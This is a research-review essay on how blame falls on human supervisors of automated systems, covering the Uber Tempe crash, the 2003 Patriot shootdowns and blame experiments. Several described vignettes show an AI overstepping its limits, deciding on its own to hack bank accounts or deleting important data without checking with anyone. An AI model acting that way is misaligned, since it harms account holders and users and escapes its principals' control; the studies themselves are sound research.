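The software detected the pedestrian early enough but never classified her as one. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine which way she was moving.

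Uber had added the one-second braking delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, so the only way to know was to watch the road. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that would prevent a collision entirely, not if it would just make one less severe. This was a veto window in reverse, because the car would do almost nothing unless the operator acted.

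The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car had no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British group, ran a physical test with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems and left Volvo's system on.

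The operator was streaming a television show on the phone throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one continuous 26.5-second period on the same stretch of road. The operator told investigators that they had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradict this.

NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet away. Drivers in a curve rarely look beyond their own lane, so even a careful operator might not have noticed her before then. Full braking would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds.

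That estimate looks cautious. NTSB appears to have subtracted the whole 2.1 seconds from the time available, but a car takes longer to reach the same spot when it is braking. At that rate of braking, the car needed only about 70 feet to stop, a distance it covered in little more than a second without braking. So the operator could have started braking roughly a second later than NTSB estimated.

NTSB also strongly criticized Uber. Its self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched recordings from the cameras facing the operators. Even so, in less than a year, reviews of the recordings had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. NTSB found no evidence that anyone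 had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The operator had received an award for good performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The operator does not fit the definition of a moral crumple zone well. They had limited control over the software, but they could take control of the car at any moment by braking or steering. They had a clear view, enough time to react, and three weeks of training that covered jaywalking pedestrians. By the control condition, they deserve some blame for watching television instead of the road.

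Losing concentration after an uneventful hour is very hard to avoid, but choosing to stream a show is not, and the operator began streaming before the car even reached a public road. A defender of the operator could answer that attention is not fully under anyone's control. The NTSB says research consistently finds humans very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and it describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

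Uber's position was different because it had to plan for a whole workforce. It employed 254 operators in Tempe, and phone violations among them showed that it could expect some to stop watching. Being able to predict such lapses makes an employer more blameworthy for relying on one person's attention as the last safeguard, though it doesn't excuse the person who lapses. Both the operator and Uber could have prevented this death, and both can be blamed for it.

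The operator may still have taken more than a fair share of the blame. NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, but it does publish a "probable cause," which is easy to read as a verdict. In this case it named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. Yet NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organizations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. Prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

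The crash is also a small test of whether the threat of blame strengthens control. Operators knew they could be fired for using a phone, and the operator in this crash used one anyway. But the threat was weak because Uber rarely checked. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera system might work better, but mainly because it catches the lapse before an accident instead of punishing it afterwards.

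### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, comes closer to a veto window. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a human authorizes it (approve-first). In automatic mode, it fires unless a human stops it (execute-unless-vetoed). Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

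Patriot therefore hit a friendly aircraft in 18% of its engagements, but on only about one in 20,000 friendly flights. An operator could easily watch the screen for weeks without seeing a serious mistake. That experience would have taught operators to trust the system in general, which was of little help in the rare moments when it was about to fire and nearly one target in five was friendly.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22 when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* summarizes the British inquiry, which found the classification criteria too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft's "friend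 or foe" transponder had also failed, although FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the crew thought it was working normally.

The Patriot operators had few ways to check the computer's classification of a target. MIT Technology Review describes screens that displayed the computer's conclusions as icons, so operators relied heavily on the classification itself to judge whether it was correct. They could look for a friendly identification signal, but the Tornado's transponder wasn't sending one.

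The general who asked for a study of the shootdowns described the Patriot operators' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Their training made matters worse. According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but training never covered this. Patriot's culture encouraged operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. It is hard to argue that a crew should have known about a weakness their own organization had taught them to ignore.

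No one became an obvious moral crumple zone after the Tornado was shot down. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) did cite a weakness among Patriot operators, whose skill at keeping track of all aircraft had atrophied, but it attributed this to 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures and rules. British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

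The second shootdown went differently. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired, so they had units leave the system in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, commanders had improvised an approve-first rule on top of a system that otherwise fired unless someone vetoed it.

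On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18, and the jet's pilot died.

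The director had approved the launch without meaning to, so the order, like the grid operator's silence, was not a sign of consent under Simmons's conditions. Commanders had added a human decision to the system without making sure everyone understood what it would do.

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director. It faulted the director for not using the veto after launch, when the board thought there was enough evidence to stop the engagement. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command's public summary also said soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gave no details. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible" (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation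 Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

Hawley is not neutral, since he advised the Army against relying on automatic mode as early as 1992. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, and said that this suited heavy missile attacks but not conditions with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

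Giving the people at the console more control may not be enough. The military has long required "positive human control" of automated weapons, but Hawley says nobody has clearly defined it. In practice, he says, it can mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station," which makes that person a supervisor in name only. Hawley also thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated.

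After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. No Patriots were launched again in that phase of the war, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval in time, so the new default protected friendly aircraft by largely giving up the system's main purpose. In a large missile attack, the rule could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

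### Who gets blamed

The Therac-25 radiation machine is the main contrast, because its technicians were not blamed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader explanation, in which overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators led people to ignore or discount the incidents. So even in this case, the manufacturer was not the only party that could have acted sooner.

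| Case | What the human could see | What the human could do | Time | Blamed first | Blamed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Misleading water readings | Override the safety pumps | Hours | Operators | Also designers, managers and regulators |
| Therac-25 | A message suggesting no dose | Repeat the dose | No fixed deadline | Manufacturer and computer | Also poor risk assessment by operators and regulators |
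| Tornado | A "missile" with no friendly signal | Fire or hold fire | Very little | Operators' skills, among other causes | Classification criteria, rules, training and the transponder |
| F/A-18 | A false missile track | Keep launchers on standby, or abort in flight | Very little | Tactical director and crews | Also system design and training |
| Air France 447 | Unreliable speeds and an intermittent stall warning | Fly by hand | About 4.5 minutes | Pilots | Courts also tried the airline and manufacturer |
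| Uber | The road, clearly | Brake or steer | 2 to 4 seconds | Operator | Also Uber, the pedestrian and Arizona |

Limited control does not predict blame very well in these cases. The Uber operator had a clear view and a working brake, and took much of the blame. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado knew much less about the situation they faced, and took little of the blame.

Whether someone had broken a rule may be a better predictor of blame. The Uber operator had ignored the ban on phones, and Central Command said that soldiers had violated launch procedures in the F/A-18 shootdown. The crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules. Six cases can only suggest a pattern, and Three Mile Island fits this one loosely at best.

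If the pattern is real, organizations can create crumple zones without intending to, because they write the rules. Uber required its operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, watch the road continuously and report unusual events. It allowed up to ten hours of driving, and hardly anyone could do all of that for a whole shift. When a rule is this hard to follow, almost any operator on duty during an accident will have broken it, and an investigator will be able to prove it from the video. The ban on phones was different, because anyone could have followed it.

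Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that a system's operators acted in good faith and made the best judgments they could with the information they had. This is a sensible starting point for Patriot and Three Mile Island, but much less convincing for Tempe. An investigator who never gave up the assumption could not conclude that any operator had been careless.

### Famous accidents and hindsight

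Investigators write long reports when a supervisor fails and somebody dies, but they usually have nothing to investigate when a supervisor notices a problem and brakes in time. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators probably prevented some collisions, but readers cannot tell how many from a report on one death. One of the few interventions the NTSB does describe appears in a list of crashes because the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one.

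Focusing on famous accidents can also hide moral crumple zones. If a warehouse fires a worker over a minor collision that a robot caused, no national board will reconstruct the seconds before the collision. Unfair blame could be more common in such cases than in the famous ones, where investigators, journalists and lawyers eventually look beyond the operator.

Hindsight is a problem even for thorough investigators. The Army board knew that the missile track was false when it decided that the tactical director should have stopped the engagement, and Hawley calls this obvious hindsight bias. The NTSB's vice chairman wrote that the Tempe crash was predictable except for its exact time and place. That is true in a sense, but many crashes that never happen are predictable in the same sense.

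Warnings from before an accident are better evidence, because nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcome. Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the risks behind famous disasters and failed to act on them. Hawley's 1992 paper on automation in air defense is a good example. More than a decade later, an officer who had helped investigate the shootdowns told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. But people look for old warnings only after something has gone wrong, and warnings about accidents that never happened stay in the files. It is therefore hard to know how many other warnings the Army would have had to act on to be sure of acting on Hawley's.

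## Experiments on who gets blamed

Real accidents differ in many ways, so accident reports can't show how much a supervisor's lack of control affects the blame. Experimenters can write two versions of the same accident that differ in only one way. They usually give volunteers a short description, or vignette, and ask how much each party is to blame, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The volunteers know the accident is invented, so their ratings are closer to a newspaper reader's first impression than to a verdict. First impressions still matter, because Elish suggests that crumple zones tend to form in the first days after an accident.

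### When the human and the machine both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with two drivers. The main driver steered, and the second was supposed to watch and step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine, and in every story the car killed someone. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and, in most of the studies, how far each had caused the death.

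In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did not intervene, which is close to a missed veto. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine, though the gap varied a lot between the five studies.

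| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Several kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Repeat, with one-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Stories that looked like newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last figure is probably the best guide to American opinion, and it is small. Participants in that study gave the machine about 66 points and the human about 69.

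The blame ratings for the machine fit Elish's metaphor better, because the human did protect the technology. In the first study, a machine that was heading for the pedestrian scored 68 when the second driver was another machine and 57 when the second driver was a human. In the second study, a fully automated car scored 76, and a machine driver with a human supervisor scored 60. The machine behaved identically each time, but adding a human who failed to step in lowered its blame by 11 to 16 points.

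Having the last chance to prevent the death made no consistent difference to blame. Across the five studies, the second driver got between 7 points less and 2 points more blame than the main driver. People apparently didn't single out supervisors for having a veto, but they also gave them little credit for not driving.

These experiments provide little evidence about nominal supervisors, because the stories did not limit the second driver's time or information. Participants could reasonably assume that the human could have swerved but didn't bother to, in which case they were right to blame the human.

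### When the human is less able to intervene

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, asked participants directly about the driver's ability. They gave each of 250 licensed drivers one of five versions of a crash. A partially automated car has been driving itself successfully for a long time when it meets an unfamiliar situation and signals the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to take over and the car crashes. In one version, Robyn has been paying full attention. In the other four, Robyn has been distracted for a shorter or longer time, either deliberately (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or by daydreaming.

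In the statistical model, Robyn's baseline responsibility was about 78 out of 100, with the car 65 points lower and its manufacturer 56 points lower. Participants recognized that distraction had made Robyn less aware of the road and less able to take over, but their ratings of Robyn's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held Robyn. The data don't rule out a small effect, but even at the edge of the margin of error, a driver rated 30 points less able would have received only about 7 points less responsibility.

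Participants blamed distracted drivers more than the attentive one, but they treated deliberate distraction and daydreaming much alike. They did not shift blame to the car or its maker when Robyn was distracted, and they blamed even the attentive Robyn far more than the car.

Beckers and colleagues think this pattern is unreasonable, because supervising automation makes drivers lose attention. But participants may have blamed the driver for an earlier choice. Many commented that the driver had chosen to buy or drive such a car, or should have known from the manual what it required. If Robyn freely chose to read the news, being unable to react a minute later is not much of an excuse. This reasoning is weaker for a driver who was daydreaming, since nobody decides to daydream, and weaker still for one who was watching the road the whole time.

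Participants also may not have known how hard supervision is. Few mentioned human limits such as slow reactions, and those who did held the driver less responsible. The participants' median age was 25, and about four in five had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car. More experienced drivers might answer differently.

Beckers and colleagues also cite several earlier studies of fully autonomous cars with no steering wheel, pedal, switch or button that would let the person inside override them. In those studies, people shifted responsibility from the driver to the car or its manufacturer. When the driver had some way to override the car, people held the driver about as responsible as someone driving manually.

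Together, these results suggest that blame depends heavily on whether a person has a control and hardly at all on whether the person can use it in time. If this holds generally, nominal vetoes are a serious problem, because a company could shift blame from its software to its night-shift operators by installing a Stop button, even if ten seconds is never long enough to decide whether to press it.

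The evidence for this is indirect, because taking the steering wheel out of a car also turns its driver into a passenger, and people may blame passengers less for reasons unrelated to override. A cleaner experiment would keep the operator's job the same, add only an override button, and vary whether the operator had ten seconds or ten minutes to use it. It could also test whether people blame an operator more after a warning too short to act on than after no warning, as the contrast between Three Mile Island and the Therac-25 suggests. Robyn always got a warning, so Beckers and colleagues could not compare the two.

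### Working with a machine or with a colleague

Perhaps people hold whoever makes the final decision responsible, and would do so even if a human had made the original mistake. An experimenter can test this by replacing the machine with a person and keeping the rest of the story the same.

*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2022) reports two sets of experiments with Americans eligible for jury service, one of them about car crashes. In the main crash study, 30 people each read 16 reports of crashes in which an AI had handed control to a human driver. They rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28, although some of the drivers took the wheel only about once a month and some crashed within moments of the handoff. The averages were similar when further groups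 of 30 rated fault between the driver and the AI's developers (12.5) or between the driver and the company that made the AI (15.4).

The crash study alone can't establish that this is a bias against humans, as Avery calls it. The human was driving when each car crashed, in some cases after half an hour or more at the wheel. By then the driver was in much the same position as any other driver, and it is natural to blame a driver for a crash.

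The more informative experiment is set in a court where an expert adviser recommends bail. A judge must review each case and is ultimately responsible, though judges rarely depart from the recommendation. The adviser labels a 26-year-old Black man a high risk and recommends bail of $40,000 rather than the more usual $5,000. The judge agrees. The man cannot pay and spends significant time in jail before the court drops the charges. Researchers later conclude that the decision may have reflected racial bias.

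Half of the 130 participants read that the adviser was an AI, and half read that it was a human. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser). The average rating was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human. The judge had the same duties and made the same mistake in both versions, but participants put about nine points more of the blame on the judge when the adviser was an AI.

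In a follow-up with 80 participants, Avery gave half of them information about research showing that handoffs put the human at a disadvantage. Their average score was 49.4, against 38.3 for those who had only the original story. This suggests that educating jurors could correct some of the imbalance, but Avery had told them outright that handoffs set the human up for failure, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. A score of 50 also isn't necessarily right, because a judge who must review each recommendation, and has time to do it, may well deserve more than half of the fault.

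The extra blame on humans also appears when nobody is supervising. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans together with either an AI or a colleague. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider.

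Participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to employees working with an AI than to employees working with a colleague. (A table in the paper gives the largest difference as 14.2, but the averages in the text imply 13.2.) The differences were similar for serious fraud and a minor filing error, and whether participants judged someone else or imagined themselves as the employee.

In the first experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI gave themselves 48 out of 100 points of blame, leaving slightly more than half for the AI. With a human colleague, they gave themselves only 41.

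None of the employees had a veto window, which suggests that a human can take some of a machine's blame without one. The experiments cover only banking, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The four consistent results are unlikely to be due to chance, but independent researchers would need to repeat the work in other settings.

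The two projects found different explanations for this. Avery found that participants assigned less fault to parties they considered less capable of moral judgment, and they considered the AI much less capable than either human. Nyilasy and colleagues found no sign that a similar measure, how much of a mind people saw in the AI, explained their result. People's belief that the AI had less freedom to choose its actions explained just under half of the effect. That is weak evidence of a cause, because participants rated the AI's freedom only after assigning responsibility and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

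### Experiments in which machines get more blame

Other researchers have found the opposite. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared mistakes by automated cars with mistakes by human drivers. In two studies, people took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but blamed the automated cars more, whether the situation was harder for a machine or for a human. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Liu and Du also found that people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it, blamed the automation and its designers more, and thought the victim deserved more compensation.

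Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that participants put more blame on the party that chose the harmful act, whether that was the user or the AI. In their basic story, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. In a second experiment, some users explicitly told the AI to hack the accounts. Those users got 87 points and the AI 47. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, the ratings were much the same as when it chose only the method.

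The humans in these experiments were in very different positions.

| Study | Comparison | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | A human and a machine in the same car, both at fault | The human, by 3 to 17 points |
| Avery, on bail | A judge with an AI adviser and a judge with a human adviser | The judge with the AI, by 9 points |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | An employee working with an AI and one working with a colleague | The employee with the AI, by 7 to 14 points |
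| Franklin and colleagues | An automated car and a human driver, each making a mistake | The automated car |
| Carro and Lagnado | A user and an AI that hacks bank accounts | Whichever of them chose to hack |

Separating machines that act alone from machines that work with a human resolves much of the apparent conflict. People in Awad and colleagues' study put a lot of blame on a fully automated car, as Franklin and colleagues would predict, but blamed it less when a human was there to share the blame. Some conflict remains, because *Low-rank human-like agents* also cites an experiment in which people held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident.

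How researchers ask about blame also matters. Avery and Nyilasy and colleagues used a single scale with the human at one end and the machine (or a second human) at the other. Anyone reluctant to blame a machine could express that only by moving the slider toward the human. Awad and colleagues, who had participants rate each driver separately, attribute the gap mainly to lower blame for the machine. The evidence that people excuse a machine when a human is present is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become harsher toward the human.

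That distinction makes little difference to a supervisor when a company or court assigns blame in percentages, since any share taken off the machine has to go to somebody. It matters more to someone worried about losing a job or a reputation, because that loss depends on how bad their mistake looks, not on how it compares with the machine's.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human did it. The human got about 87 points of blame and the AI 57. When the AI was the one obeying the instruction, it got only 47. People seem to assume that a human could have refused, so a supervisor who goes along with a machine's recommendation is likely to be blamed for it.

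### Who else is available to blame

In their most useful experiment for supervisors, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, and the user gave the AI an innocent goal and left it unsupervised. Participants considered the developer highly responsible for the losses. They blamed the user significantly less than in the earlier story without a developer, although leaving the AI unsupervised should, if anything, have made the user look worse. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

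Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. If people judge real accidents the same way, the grid operator's blame may depend on whether anybody mentions the manager who set the ten-second window. A log that contains only the software's warning and the operator's lack of response omits that manager.

But people may not blame a company for its machine even when the company is on the list. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 199 American mock jurors. Each juror read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself.

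Thirty-six percent of jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two stories. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for deleting important data without checking with anyone first. Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

One juror had originally given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The juror later reduced the company's share to 30%, and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the company had taken over its AI's share, it would have had 55%.

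How often this happens depends on how one thinks the AI's share of the blame should be reassigned. If the company should absorb all of it, jurors gave some of it to someone else in 73% of the 97 cases in which they had blamed the AI. That standard is strict, because it counts jurors who merely scaled up everyone's share in proportion. If proportional scaling is allowed, the figure falls to 27%. Even that is worrying, because these jurors assigned the victim or the user more blame than their original judgments implied.

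The experiment shows that people who recognize a machine's contribution may still blame a nearby human for it once they can no longer blame the machine. Only a minority of jurors initially blamed the AI. The users in these stories were also not supervisors with veto windows, so the experiment cannot show how much blame would shift to a supervisor.

### Approving an action and failing to stop it

People often judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from a failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Execute-unless-vetoed might therefore be expected to protect supervisors from blame, because letting a veto window lapse is a failure to act, while clicking "approve" is an action. Spranca, Minsk and Baron studied omission bias in 1991. In one of their stories, a tennis player knows that an opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. The player can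 recommend the dressing or keep quiet while the opponent orders it.

A supervisor's silence is different from the tennis player's, because watching and objecting are the supervisor's job. In 1996, Haidt and Baron found that omission bias was weaker when a person's role carried a duty to act. Most people would blame a guard who walks past an unlocked gate more than a stranger who does the same. A company that makes somebody the official supervisor may therefore remove much of the leniency people usually show toward inaction.

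None of the experiments described here compares a supervisor who approved a machine's mistake with one who failed to veto the same mistake. The missed intervention in Awad and colleagues' study comes closest to a failed veto, but the study had no version in which the human approved the main driver's course. In Avery's bail experiment the judge did approve, but the accompanying crash stories involved a handoff rather than a veto. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary whether a policy requires human approval and how prominent the human's power to override is.

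A direct test would give two supervisors the same warning, information and time. One would have to press Approve for the system to act, and the other would have to press Stop to prevent it from acting. If omission bias applies, people should blame the supervisor who let the window lapse less than the one who pressed Approve. If the difference turned out to be small, the default would do little to protect supervisors from blame, even though it determines what happens in every case they don't have time to review.

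People also blame supervisors for vetoing wrongly. The estimates in Awad and colleagues' first study imply a score of about 85 for a human second driver who wrongly swerved into a pedestrian and about 76 for one who failed to swerve away, compared with about 82 and 68 in their second study. A supervisor who wrongly intervenes has nobody to share the blame with, because the machine was right.

This complicates the idea that the threat of blame strengthens control. A supervisor who can't tell whether the machine is right, and mainly wants to avoid blame, has a reason to let it carry on. Awad and colleagues also worry that drivers may learn not to correct a machine's mistakes so that the machine gets the blame for any crash.

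*Low-rank human-like agents* describes a similar result in a military example. Participants read about a dilemma in which a drone strike would prevent a likely terrorist attack but endanger a child. They held a human pilot far more responsible for canceling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. Omission bias alone would not predict this, since launching the strike is the more active choice. People may have seen the strike as the expected course and the cancellation as the pilot's personal decision. A veto window may also make the machine's plan look normal and a supervisor's objection look like something that needs defending.

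### How supervisors judge themselves

Supervisors also judge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Ten seconds after each problem began, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

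A simulated AI grayed out actions that it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one, depending on their group. Those with one action could only accept or reject the AI's choice, so their position was close to that of someone with only a veto. In the final situation, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were for it.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ detectably from one another. The one-action group also thought they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. They rated the developer about as responsible as the other groups did. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI did not change either, but the results include a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six.

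Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash by choosing a different action. Participants who had several actions to choose from still felt more responsible for it, presumably because they thought another choice might have worked. Their sense of responsibility depended on how much control they seemed to have, much as outsiders' blame seems to depend on whether the supervisor has a button to press.

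The one-action group differs from the outsiders in Beckers and colleagues' experiment, who kept blaming Robyn even when they saw that Robyn was less able to act. People who have done a task with only one available action may more easily see that they had no real choice. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, including that the one-action group judged its own simulated mistake while the outsiders judged a stranger's crash.

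Feeling more responsible did not make people better supervisors in this task. In the nine situations before the final crash, participants with one action made the best decisions, because the AI had already ruled out every wrong answer. Participants with two actions did no better than those with six. Participants rejected every available action in only about 3% of decisions in the group with one action, and in fewer than 2% in each of the other groups. If the AI had been wrong in those earlier situations, the group with one action would have needed to notice the error and reject the action. Faas and colleagues did not test whether they would, because the AI always left the correct action available until the last situation.

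## Experiments on whether supervisors can use a veto

To measure how much control a veto gives, an experimenter has to make the machine go wrong on purpose and count how often the supervisor stops it. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues did not test whether people veto a machine's mistakes.

To stop a bad action, the supervisor has to get to it before the veto window closes and then recognize that it is bad. The share of bad actions stopped is therefore the share the supervisor gets to in time multiplied by the share of those the supervisor recognizes as bad. If the window is too short for any check, the first share is close to zero, however skilled or motivated the supervisor is.

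### Response times

Most measurements of how fast supervisors respond come from cars that drive themselves for a while and then prompt the driver to take over. Taking over requires more than vetoing, but both begin with noticing a signal and reacting to it.

According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, drivers take over in 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Those figures come from 520 cases in a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Four car manufacturers reported another 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with an average of 1.14 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* found no agreed figure that applies to every situation.

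The average response time is also the wrong number for setting a window, because a few slow responses can cause all the failures while barely changing the average. Suppose that 95 out of 100 drivers take over in two seconds and the other five take 12 seconds. The average is 2.5 seconds. A five-second warning is twice that, but the five slow drivers still crash.

The meta-analysis cannot show how many drivers were slow, because each takeover time in its data is the average for one experimental condition, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses the data. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a review that found most research in the field still reports averages.

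Even with the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, an average reaction time isn't enough to determine how often drivers will react too slowly. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers in a simulator reacted in 3.12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, about one response in 800 would take longer than five seconds. But reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses. A lognormal curve, which has this shape, would put about one response in 160 above five seconds with the same average and standard deviation. A designer who knew only those two numbers could be wrong about the failure rate by a factor of five.

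The 2.72-second average has nevertheless begun to serve as a safety threshold. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes it as generally considered the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely, although many drivers must have needed longer than the average. In the same paper's road tests, two cars reached the limits of their steering systems and began to drift out of the lane. One warned the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds, both less than the fastest average in the meta-analysis.

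Takeover times also measure only when a driver starts to act, not whether the driver has understood the situation. This matters less on a road, where a driver who looks up and sees brake lights knows what to do. The grid operator could probably have pressed Stop within three seconds, but needed the several minutes to find out whether to press it.

### Attention

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) gives the classic explanation of why supervisors miss things. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Their skills fade from lack of practice, but the unusual failures they have to handle take more skill than the routine work did. A more reliable machine also gives them less to see, which makes it harder to keep watching. Improving the automation can therefore leave supervisors worse prepared for the failures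 that remain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, claiming that overseeing them makes people worse at oversight.

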